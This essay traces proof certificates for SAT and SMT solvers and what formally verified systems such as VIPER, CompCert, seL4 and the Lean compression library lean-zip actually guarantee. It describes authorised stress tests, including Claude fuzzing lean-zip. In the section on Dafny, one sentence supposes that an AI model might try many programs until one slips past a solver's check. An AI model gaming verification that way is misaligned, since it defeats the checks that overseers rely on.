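2. Supplier and recipient both run a simple program that turns the code into a formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. For an instruction that reads memory, for example, the formula states that the code may read that address.
3. The supplier proves the formula by any available means and sends the proof along with the code.
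4. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the code at full speed as often as needed.

The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the code. If somebody tampers with it in transit, either the check fails or the altered code is safe too. Checking a proof in Necula's system amounts to type checking, as it does in Lean, and he estimated that a simple checker would take a couple of pages of code. His filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent ones in the interpreted language that operating systems used for filtering. But they contained no loops, and he doubted that people could produce such proofs for realistic programs without compilers that generated them.

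Many everyday algorithms can supply evidence too. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) count more than a hundred that do in *Certifying Algorithms*. One is equivalent to seating guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. The certificate is the seating plan if one exists, and otherwise a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. A person can check the ring without knowing that every impossible guest list contains one.

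Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after they found a bug in LEDA, their own library of algorithms. A certificate supports only one answer, so the program may still go wrong on the next input, but the user will notice when it does.

### A certificate for "impossible"

A SAT solver looks for a way to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Take these three clauses:

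- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b

The solver reports that the formula is satisfiable and gives an assignment in which a and b are both true. Anyone can check this by substitution, and the check stays easy with a million variables. Adding a fourth clause, "not a or not b", makes the formula unsatisfiable. Two variables have only four possible assignments to try, but 300 variables have more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the solver has to provide some other evidence.

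In the standard file format, 1 stands for a, 2 for b, a minus sign for "not", and 0 for the end of a clause. The first line gives the numbers of variables and clauses:

```
p cnf 2 4
 1  2 0
 1 -2 0
-1  2 0
-1 -2 0
```

The certificate has two lines:

```
1 0
0
```

The first line adds the clause "a". The second adds the empty clause, the same contradiction that a resolution prover tries to derive. For each line, the checker assumes the new clause is false and follows the consequences. Whenever a clause has only one alternative left, that alternative must be true. The line passes if this process, called unit propagation, leads to a contradiction.

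| New clause | Assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| a | a is false | "a or b" makes b true, and "a or not b" then fails |
| empty clause | none | the new clause makes a true, "not a or b" makes b true, and "not a or not b" then fails |

Both lines pass, so the four clauses contradict one another.

Suppose a faulty solver had produced the same certificate for only the first three clauses. The first line would still pass because it needs only two of them. On the second line, the checker would make a and b true, which satisfies every clause, so it would find no contradiction and reject the certificate.

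Modern solvers can produce such certificates with little extra work. When a solver's search reaches a dead end, it records a new clause that keeps it from repeating the mistake. According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), these clauses all pass the test above, so the solver only has to print them in the order it learns them.

### Deletions and "without loss of generality"

The most widely used format, DRAT, extends this scheme. In *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, Heule (2016) wanted proofs that were compact, easy for solvers to write, efficient for a program to check, and able to cover every technique the best solvers used.

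A line that starts with "d" deletes a clause. Long proofs accumulate so many clauses that keeping them all would slow the checker down. The checker can delete any clause without justification, because dropping a requirement never makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

DRAT also lets a solver add a clause that does not follow from the others, as long as adding it cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. For example, the clauses "a or b" and "not a or b" require b to be true but allow a to be either true or false, so "not a" does not follow from them. Adding "not a" is still harmless, because any solution in which a is true remains a solution if a is switched to false.

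The checker can confirm this without finding a solution. Switching a to false can break only clauses that contain a, and the only such clause is "a or b", which would break only if b were false. The checker therefore assumes that a is true and b is false, but this makes "not a or b" false. So the switch never breaks anything, and the checker accepts the new clause. Mathematicians use the same kind of reasoning when they write "without loss of generality".

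DRAT proofs are short because they leave out how each clause follows, so the checker has to work that out, and doing so efficiently takes complicated code. Heule's own checker, DRAT-trim, ignores certain deletions to save time, so it can accept a proof that breaks the format's rules or reject one that follows them. Even so, an accepted proof is still a valid refutation with those deletions left out.

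Some researchers preferred resolution proofs, which list the exact clauses used in every step. In *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, Van Gelder reported checking some larger than 1,600 gigabytes, and he saw no hope of automatically verifying the checkers for rival formats. But solver developers found resolution proofs too complicated to produce and too large to store. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) dropped them because no recent participant had shown interest in them.

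Later tools combined short proofs with simple checking. An untrusted program reads the solver's proof and writes a longer version that records which clauses each step needs. A second program, which has been proved correct, checks the longer version. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists several such pipelines for 2026, including one whose checker, cake_lpr, comes from the developers of CakeML. Van Gelder was therefore too pessimistic about verifying checkers.

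### How competitions changed the habit

Solver developers had good reason to distrust one another's programs. *Certifying SAT Proofs*, a set of lecture slides, lists documented bugs in several kinds of solver and notes that winners of the 2011 and 2012 hardware model checking competitions gave contradictory results, so at least one winner must have been wrong.

The SAT Competition's 2011 rules required main-track solvers to print an assignment for satisfiable formulas but did not require a proof for unsatisfiable ones. In 2013 the organisers made proofs compulsory in special tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. By 2016, according to *SAT Competition 2016*, an unsatisfiable problem in the main track counted as solved only if DRAT-trim accepted the proof. Under the competition's current *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a wrong certificate leads to disqualification, as does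 a wrong answer.

This gave anyone who wanted to win a reason to add proof output. In a talk on two decades of the competition, the solver developer Armin Biere calls the results since 2013 "much more trusted". The demand for proofs is stronger still for mathematical problems, where Heule (2018) calls a solver's result without a proof "almost worthless" in *Formal Verification of Unsatisfiability Results*.

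The alternative is to verify the solver itself. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (2020) describes a fully verified SAT solver that is as fast as an equivalent one in C# and about half as fast as one in C++. The solver uses DPLL, an algorithm from the 1960s that lacks the clause learning of modern solvers. Nordström argues in *Proofs, Proof Logging, Trust, and Certification* (2021) that verification cannot yet handle the complexity of the best solvers, though he calls recent work on SAT exciting. Certificates also let developers rewrite their solver every year without repairing a correctness proof.

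### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers a, b and c, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot.

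Heule and colleagues used one variable per number, with "true" for red. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of the numbers to be red and the other requiring at least one to be blue. The formula for 7,825 has nearly 19,000 such clauses. A computer can check a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. To show that none exists for 7,825, they divided the problem into a million cases and ran a solver on each. This took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores.

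The solver wrote a DRAT proof for every case, and another proof showed that the million cases covered all the possibilities. Together the proofs took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Heule and colleagues therefore published 68 gigabytes of data recording how they had split the problem into cases. Anyone can regenerate the proofs from this data in 13,000 processor hours and check them in another 16,000.

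Checking the proof took about as long as finding it, although checking is supposed to be much easier. Once Heule and colleagues had split up a typical case, the solver needed 48 seconds for it and the checker needed 61. The checker's advantage was its simplicity. Heule had manually adjusted the program that split the cases, which cut the expected running time from 300,000 hours to 35,000. A mistake in those adjustments could have wasted a lot of electricity, but it could not have produced a false theorem, because the checker does not depend on them.

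The computation also partly explained why 7,825 fails. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so giving 7,825 either colour would complete a triple of a single colour. But nobody has a short argument for why those four numbers must be coloured that way, and Heule and colleagues describe proofs from SAT solvers as "a giant heap of random information".

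The certificate covers only the clauses, so someone still has to check that the clauses express the problem about triples. Heule and colleagues generated the clauses with 19 lines of C, which people can check by reading. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture* later made this check formal with a proof in Coq.

Storing such a proof may soon be unnecessary. SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026), a research group's announcement, describes checking a proof in real time while many processors are still solving the problem. A checker that keeps pace with the solver can discard each step after checking it, much as an LCF kernel does.

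### Why SMT was harder

An SMT solver has to justify much more than the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose x and y are whole numbers, f is some function, and we ask whether these three conditions can hold together:

- x > 3
- x < 2 or y = x
- f(x) and f(y) are different

The solver first treats "x > 3", "x < 2", "y = x" and "f(x) = f(y)" as true-or-false variables and passes the formula to a SAT solver. The SAT solver might make x > 3 and x < 2 both true. A component for arithmetic detects that this is impossible and adds the clause "not x > 3, or not x < 2". The SAT solver's next assignment must then make y = x true. A component for equality adds "not y = x, or f(x) = f(y)", because equal inputs give equal outputs. With these two clauses, the formula has no solution.

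A DRAT proof could certify the last step but not the two added clauses, because the checker has no rules for numbers or functions. The arithmetic clause needs a proof that no number is both above 3 and below 2, and the equality clause needs a different kind of proof. Real solvers also handle arrays, text and the fixed-width numbers processors use, and they apply hundreds of simplifications to formulas before the search begins. Each of these features needs its own rules in the certificate and code in the checker.

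These features can also contain bugs. In 2009 Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere tested SMT solvers with randomly generated formulas and found crashes and wrong answers. Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su described a much larger testing campaign in 2020. Their tool, OpFuzz, took existing test formulas, replaced an operator with another that fits in the same place, and compared the answers of two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4. After a year of testing, the solvers' developers had confirmed 819 distinct bugs, including 184 soundness bugs. De Moura, who created Z3 with Nikolaj Bjørner, said in 2026 that users still find wrong answers from it.

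These numbers overstate the danger to verification. To prove a claim, a verification tool uses a solver to check whether the claim's negation is satisfiable. If the solver wrongly reports that it is, the proof fails and the user loses some time. A false claim can look proved only if the solver wrongly reports that the negation is unsatisfiable.

Newer solvers can justify more of their answers. Cvc5, the successor to CVC4, records detailed proofs for many kinds of reasoning. Carcara, a separate program from 2023, checks SMT proofs in the Alethe format, and Lean-SMT, from 2025, turns cvc5's proofs into steps that Lean's kernel checks. But SMT developers are still under less pressure to produce proofs than SAT developers are. The annual competition, SMT-COMP (2026), has a track in which organisers validate satisfying assignments, but no track for proofs of unsatisfiability.

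### Sledgehammer keeps only the useful facts

Isabelle's Sledgehammer gets by with very little evidence from an outside prover. When a user calls it on a goal, it does the following:

1. It selects several hundred facts from Isabelle's library that look relevant.
2. It translates these facts and the goal into the languages of several outside provers, which it runs at the same time.
3. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer notes which facts the proof used, often only a handful.
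4. It gives those facts to Isabelle's own provers, such as `metis`, which looks for a new proof and sends every step through the kernel.

The user typically ends up with one line in the file, containing `metis` and the names of a few facts. `metis` is weaker than the outside provers and would fail if given several hundred facts, but it can usually find a proof from five.

This arrangement tolerates mistakes that could otherwise let in false theorems. Early versions of Sledgehammer left out most type information when they translated a goal, because the outside provers ran faster without it. The provers sometimes found invalid proofs that confused, for example, a number with a set. `metis` could not rebuild these proofs in Isabelle, so Isabelle did not accept them. But `metis` sometimes fails to rebuild a correct proof too, and the user then has to find another way to prove the goal.

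### Shankar's argument

In *Trust and Automation in Verification Tools* (2008), Natarajan Shankar warned that demanding full proofs from every tool could severely limit both what the tools do and how fast they do it. Shankar was a developer of PVS, the prover that Griffioen and Huisman had marked down for soundness, so he knew the appeal of fast automation. He didn't think verifying the tools themselves was the answer either, and wrote in *The Kernel of Truth* that this is impractical in most cases.

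He proposed leaving the fast tools untrusted and having a slower, verified checker go over their results. The checker would contain its own satisfiability solver to fill in omitted steps, so the fast tool could supply a few hints instead of a complete proof. According to a grant summary on Grantome, untrusted tools could also help to verify the checker if somebody independently certified the result. Engineers could use quick answers while they worked and certify them later. In *Interaction and Automation*, Shankar (2009) sums up his view of the old dispute between the two camps: "Interaction without automation is laborious" and "Automation without interaction is misguided".

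Shankar's fear about proof generation was exaggerated for SAT, since the best solvers now routinely produce proofs. But they can do so with little overhead because DRAT leaves much of the reasoning to the checker, which is close to what he recommended. The competition's pipelines, in which a verified checker checks the proofs from a fast solver, also closely resemble his design. Sledgehammer goes further, since its evidence is little more than a list of names and `metis` has to search for the proof again. His warning applies better to SMT, where developers have had to work out how to justify one feature after another.

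### Tools that still take the solver's answer

Regehr, a computer scientist who has built program verifiers, observes on his blog that the vast majority of them produce no proof that another program could check. Users therefore need some other reason to trust these tools.

Dafny is a programming language in which people write specifications alongside the code, and Verus lets them do the same in Rust. Suppose a function returns x if x is at least 0 and −x otherwise, and its specification requires the result never to be negative. Dafny translates this into a formula stating that the function ran as written and returned a negative number, then sends the formula to the solver Z3. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", Dafny reports that the function meets its specification. Verus normally uses Z3 in the same way, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" could lead either tool to approve a faulty program.

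Users accept automatic solvers mainly because they save work. The blog microkerneldude reproduces a table in which a system verified with Dafny needed five lines of proof per line of code, two verified with Verus needed ten or fewer, and seL4, an operating-system core verified in Isabelle, needed twenty. The blog calls the comparison flawed, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but programmers clearly have less to write when they can leave routine steps to the solver Z3.

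The risk is also smaller than a list of solver bugs suggests. For a solver bug to let a faulty program pass, Z3 has to give a wrong answer on the formula that should have exposed the fault. Programmers make mistakes far more often than that, and Dafny catches many of them. A proof from Z3 would not remove all the risk, because Dafny could still translate the program into the wrong formula. But as with the soundness bugs in PVS, the rarity of such errors is less reassuring when an attacker or an AI model may try many programs until one passes.

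*Who Verifies the Verifiers?* describes a simple SAT solver written in Dafny and proved correct. Dafny's proofs rely on Z3, a much more complicated solver that nobody has verified. The developers defend this as a good trade-off between speed and trustworthiness, which is fair, but it leaves open the question of who verifies Z3.

Slides from CSLib (2026), a computer science library for Lean, outline a way to keep the convenience of automatic solvers while checking their answers. Programmers would write in languages such as Rust, Python or C, and a translator would turn their code and specifications into Boole, a language inside Lean. Lean would then generate formulas that Lean-SMT, `grind` or an AI model could try to prove. Lean's kernel would check every proof, so Z3 or any other solver could be used without adding it to the trusted computing base. Users would still have to trust the translation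 into Boole, including how it interprets each programming language.

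## What have verified systems guaranteed in practice?

Kernels and certificates establish that one formula follows from others, but somebody who buys a verified chip wants to know whether it works. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof could guarantee that, which led to an angry dispute. Researchers have since tested several verified systems hard enough to find the limits of their guarantees.

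### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer held that one can prove an algorithm correct but not a program. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, so people can prove theorems about it as they can about triangles. A program, in Fetzer's sense, makes a physical machine do something. We know how physical machines behave only from experience, and experience never makes the next run certain. Fetzer therefore wrote that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

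He was criticizing a view that Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, had actually put in writing. Hoare had called programming an exact science and said that one can in principle find out every consequence of running a program from its text, "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Taken literally, this is false, since you can't tell from a program's text that a memory chip is about to fail.

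Ten researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Peter Neumann of SRI, responded with a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he was attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees about hardware. They added that he seemed unaware of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and chips. Fetzer named them "The Gang of Ten", compared them to religious zealots, and suggested that they ride on cruise missiles to verify the programs that the missiles generate in flight. The editor, Peter Denning, stood by the article, which had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

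Despite the insults, the two sides agreed that a proof can't provide certainty about running programs. The ten accepted this when they denied that anyone had promised such certainty. Other critics were more explicit. The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who treated verification as a physical science that aims at very accurate predictions. They thought the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description was too small to matter. Dobson and Randell, whom the journal had asked to put the quarrel in perspective, wrote that a proof only rules out certain kinds of error and that the field had oversold itself. Fetzer told the ten that he did not consider verification useless, but objected to people pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee how a program would perform.

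Barwise thought the defenders had retreated too far. All applied mathematics uses models, and a theorem about a model is informative about the world to the extent that the model fits it. He called forgetting the difference between the model and the world the Fallacy of Identification. But he saw no special problem with computers. If anything, models of computers are better than most, because people designed the machines and know how they are supposed to work. This seems the right answer to Fetzer, and it turns a question of principle into a practical one about how well the models fit.

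In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2019) replies much more briefly to the claim that verification is impossible. Proving that a program meets its specification takes a single step if everything satisfies that specification. This refutes the literal claim, but it also makes "verified" almost meaningless until somebody states the specification.

### What was proved about VIPER?

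Both sides in the quarrel cited Avra Cohn of Cambridge. The ten recommended her report on a microprocessor called VIPER, and Fetzer praised a forthcoming paper of hers, although she and two other Cambridge researchers had rejected his analysis in the same issue.

Three engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made it stop if it detected an internal error. They wrote its specification in a logical language so that others could verify it. The laboratory hired the Cambridge group to do much of the verification in HOL between 1986 and 1987.

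The designers described VIPER at several levels of detail. The top-level specification sets out what each instruction does to the memory and the visible registers. The "major state" model breaks each instruction into a sequence of events. The block model contains units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, with the connections between them. Below that come the circuit of logic gates and the chip itself. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explains how far the proofs had got:

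| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The major state model agrees with the top-level specification | Cohn had proved it |
| The block model has a certain effect for each instruction | Cohn had proved it, assuming no resets or time-outs |
| The block model agrees with the top-level specification | unfinished |
| The gate-level circuit is correct | a designer had checked it by a kind of simulation, without a formal proof |
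| The chip matches the circuit | beyond the reach of proof |

The one finished comparison established little. Both models used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so Cohn never had to evaluate it, and the proof would have succeeded whether or not VIPER added correctly. The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against that specification could show that resetting works.

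Cohn found mistakes in the top-level specification and in the major state model. The chips seemed to be free of them, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This weakens the argument that a proof protects customers, because if errors in the specification did not carry over to the chips, a correct specification might not have carried over either.

She also made a mistake herself when translating the block model into logic. The designers had supplied the model partly as a diagram, and she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and discovered the error only later, during an unsystematic inspection. HOL could not have caught it, because her deductions from the wrong description were valid.

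Promotional material from the laboratory and from Charter Technologies described VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another firm claimed in an article that there was a proof for the gate-level design. Cohn wrote that one could call the second claim false, and she warned that such assurances could be catastrophic in safety-critical uses.

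In 1991 Charter sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented what had been proved. Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on it. A judge would have had to decide what counts as a proof, which experts were still disputing bitterly in print. MacKenzie wrote about the affair in 1991 in *The fangs of the VIPER*.

The gap Fetzer described between logic and physics played only a small part in this. Nobody had completed this proof, as even a reader who accepts proofs about chips would have had to concede.

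### Testing a verified compiler

CompCert, which compiles C into processor instructions, provides a better test because its central proof is complete. Its theorem, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state it in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, is that if CompCert compiles a program successfully, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, then the resulting instructions behave as the program should. The theorem doesn't cover a program that reads past the end of an array, since C gives such a program no meaning to preserve.

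Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years trying to break CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, worked as follows:

1. Csmith writes a random C program. The program has to have exactly one correct result, so Csmith avoids all 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.
2. Several compilers translate the program.
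3. Each version runs and prints a number computed from the final values of the program's variables.
4. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the one in the minority is the suspect.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two best-known open-source compilers. GCC's developers rated 25 of the 79 serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid program and mistranslated others without warning.

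CompCert mistranslated programs too. The first one they found contained this line:

```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the comparison should return 1, for "true". CompCert's translation returned 0 because it got the signs wrong. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads C and prepares it for the verified stages, and nobody had proved anything about that code.

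Two further bugs involved the PowerPC processor. One of its instructions has a 16-bit field for a number, whose minimum is −32,768, and CompCert tried to put −44,432 there. The formal description of the PowerPC omitted this limit, so the proof was correct only for a processor without it. Users weren't harmed because the assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected the number.

Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations by CompCert's optimiser, the part that rewrites programs to make them faster. They found none, although they found such bugs in all the other compilers. This is strong evidence because they had tuned Csmith to find optimiser bugs. The evidence is weaker for features that Csmith never used, including floating-point numbers and recursion. CompCert's main developer responded to the six front-end bugs by extending the verified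 part to cover some of the code where they occurred. Even with the proof, people still need to examine CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of the processor, and to test it against other compilers. Regehr, who took part in the study, later wrote that either can increase confidence in CompCert.

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed everything else that CompCert's guarantee depends on. CompCert's developers wrote most of it in Coq, which translates the code into OCaml, and an ordinary compiler then compiles the OCaml. So a user has to trust both Coq's translation and the OCaml compiler. CompCert also calls some untrusted OCaml routines, for example to decide which values to keep in the processor's registers, but it can check their answers, much as a checker checks a solver's certificate.

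Even an untrusted routine can cause trouble if Coq models it incorrectly. In Coq, a function always returns the same result for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé wrote an OCaml routine that returns 1 on the first call, 2 on the second and so on. Coq proves that two calls to it give equal results, but the results differ when the program runs. They found no case in which this makes CompCert mistranslate a program, and they thought it very unlikely that CompCert's developers had accidentally exploited a bug in Coq. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) adds some less exotic sources of possible error. These include a pass of ordinary OCaml code that expands shorthand such as "copy this block of memory" into real instructions, and the assumption that CompCert and the compiler used for the system's libraries follow the same rules for passing data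 between functions.

CompCert's users can act on such a list. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants, one of the uses VIPER's designers had in mind. Its developers use CompCert but strictly avoid its unproved extensions, so they know which compiler features the theorem covers. VIPER's customers lacked this kind of information about its proof.

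### The assumptions behind seL4

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a proof that the 8,700 lines of C in one such kernel meet its abstract specification. The proof rules out whole classes of common faults, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved.

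"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" states at the outset that its proof assumes the C compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the machine and 600 lines of assembly code are correct. It also assumes correct management of caches, the small fast memories that hold copies of data. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the proof, explains that these assumptions matter because faults can still occur in the parts assumed correct.

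The list has changed since. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer need to trust the compiler on some types of processor, because an automatic tool verifies the compiled code. The current version for ARM processors still relies on about 340 lines of assembly code. The project has also verified an earlier version of the start-up code down to a precise specification, and expects that all the remaining software assumptions could in theory be removed. The proofs also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it matches the formal model, and that it runs within its operating conditions, so they would not cover an overheated chip. Fetzer was right that further proof cannot remove these hardware assumptions.

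seL4 also warns that users may expect things of the kernel that none of the proved properties capture. The proof that secrets do not leak, for example, covers only the routes for information that appear in the model of the machine. A program may still be able to learn something about another by measuring how long operations take, if the model leaves timing out.

Hardware researchers are now adding some of these missing details to their models. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor executes its instructions correctly and leaks no more information than a written contract allows. The contract covers part of RISC-V, an open instruction set, in about 700 lines. *Granite* lists what one still has to trust, including the contract, a model of the memory system, Rocq's kernel and the program that writes out the circuit in a standard hardware language. The processor design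 is not on the list because it was proved correct.

The contract can also come off the list of things that must be trusted. If one proof shows that a program is secure assuming the processor obeys the contract, and another shows that the processor does obey it, the final theorem is about the program running on that processor, and the contract no longer appears in it. A mistake in the contract would either make one of the two proofs fail or leave the final theorem true. VIPER's verifiers could not use this argument because the people who specified the chip and the people who manufactured it worked from different descriptions.

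### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Many online services keep copies of their data on several servers so that the service survives if a server crashes. The rules for keeping the copies in agreement are easy to get wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs that they follow such rules: IronFleet, written mostly in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both written mostly in Coq.

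They read the code and its specifications, and tested the running systems under bad conditions. Their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted writes to disk, and made the operating system return errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all:

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | A client could hide a second command inside the first |
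| Disk code | 3 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Limits on memory or message size | 3 | A server crashed when another had fallen too far behind |
| Specifications | 2 | A client program's test compared the wrong value, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report a faulty program as verified |

The first three rows belong to what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Nine of those 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. In Chapar, the proved algorithm assumed a network that delivers each message exactly once, but the shim used UDP, which may lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated packet could restore an old value, so that a reader saw the reply to a message but not the message itself.

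One bug in the third row was in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. Verdi's function listed the entries that a lagging server had missed by calling itself once for each entry, and each call used a little of the memory known as the stack. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack ran out and the program crashed. The proof that the function returns the right list was still valid, because functions in Coq never run out of memory.

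The most instructive specification bug was in IronFleet. If a client sends a request twice because the first appears to have been lost, the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's server did so, but its specification did not require it to. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this protection off, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. They may well have been right about the definition, but Fonseca and colleagues did not notice the gap at first, and an ordinary customer would be even less likely to notice it.

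Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the rules for keeping copies in agreement, which the developers had set out to prove correct. They found many mistakes in those rules when they examined known bugs in unverified systems of the same kind. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

They also conclude that the danger is concentrated in a few hundred lines at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and not in the huge operating system underneath. Their evidence about the boundary is strong, but their evidence about the operating system is weaker, because they excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers. All three systems were also research prototypes, and a commercial product's developers would probably have fixed the crashes in its disk code long before anyone studied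 it.

### A compression program verified in Lean

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that de Moura described in his talk. By one of its main theorems, if you compress any input smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original back.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on the blog kirancodes, describes how a programming-language researcher tested lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that evidence of verification would not lead Claude to give up early, and then told Claude to attack the code. Claude ran 16 testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours, feeding the library 105,823,818 inputs. It also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

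The tests exposed two faults. The first was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which the agents had proved no theorems about. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the figure with the size of the file.

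The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory and files. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. These sizes are 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so if n is 2^64 − 1, then 24 + n comes out as 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes from a file into that space. A crafted ZIP file could trigger this. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program, which is much worse than crashing it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 before the release of 14 April, which replaced the overflow with an out-of-memory error.

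The post's title is unfair to Lean because, as the post explains, neither bug was in code that Lean had proved correct. But someone whose computer crashes on a ZIP file will not care which module caused it. De Moura described the code as correct for every possible input, which was true of the compression and decompression functions at most, and kirancodes was right to object that people would take the description as a promise about the whole library.

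Claude, still unaware of the proofs, called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed. It credited Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors in any Lean program, verified or not, so its assessment is weaker evidence for the proofs than it sounds. The tests mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, and would not reveal a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing. The theorem is much better evidence that the output is correct than 105 million test runs are.

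### Where the faults lay

Nobody found verified code violating a property proved about it in any of these cases. Testers can miss violations, and four or five systems are a small sample, but these testers were skilled, and finding a violation would have been a major result for them.

The survey *QED at Large* (2020) repeats a useful division by Ramana Kumar of what one has to trust in a verified system: models of its components, components for which nobody has written a model, and the tools that check the proofs. The missing limit on PowerPC numbers and Chapar's reliable network were faults in models. CompCert's front end, most of the shim code and lean-zip's archive reader had no proof at all, and neither did Lean's runtime. IronFleet's tools supplied the third kind of fault. (None of these bugs was in a proof assistant's kernel.)

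Kumar's division leaves out the problem that a true theorem may not cover something users want. Verdi's function returned the right list but used too much memory, and IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a request twice. Proofs about programs often ignore memory and time because the mathematical functions they describe use neither. Attackers can exploit this omission.

Almost all the faults found in verified systems occurred where proved software meets other software, rather than where software meets the physical machine, as Fetzer had expected. Developers could in principle have proved most of that other software correct too. CompCert's developer did extend the proof after the tests, and seL4's developers removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct. Researchers who test software will mostly find software bugs, but the record still supports Barwise's view that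 a proof about a good model is very informative. It gives little support to the idea that the physical machine makes such proofs pointless.

### What should a "verified" label state?

Cohn proposed in 1989 that anyone who calls a system verified should state which features the specification leaves out, how detailed the models are, and what the proof assumes about starting conditions and normal use. She wanted this above all in advertising and other informal summaries, which easily omit assumptions that anyone who can read the formal theorem would find there.

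The later cases suggest a few additions. The label should state the theorem in plain words, since "verified" alone fits even Ladkin's specification that everything satisfies. It should name the parts of the product that have no proof, because customers use the whole product. It should mention memory and time, and it should give a version number, because a later addition, whether a person or an AI model wrote it, may lie outside the proof. For lean-zip in April 2026, such a label might have read:

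- **Proved:** for any input under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.
- **Not proved:** anything about opening ZIP archives, or about how much memory or time the program needs.
- **Assumed:** Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime are correct, as are the C compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

The two faults Claude found fall under the second and third lines. Nobody could have predicted the arithmetic error in the runtime from this label, but a tester who read it would have known to check the archive reader and the runtime before the compression code.

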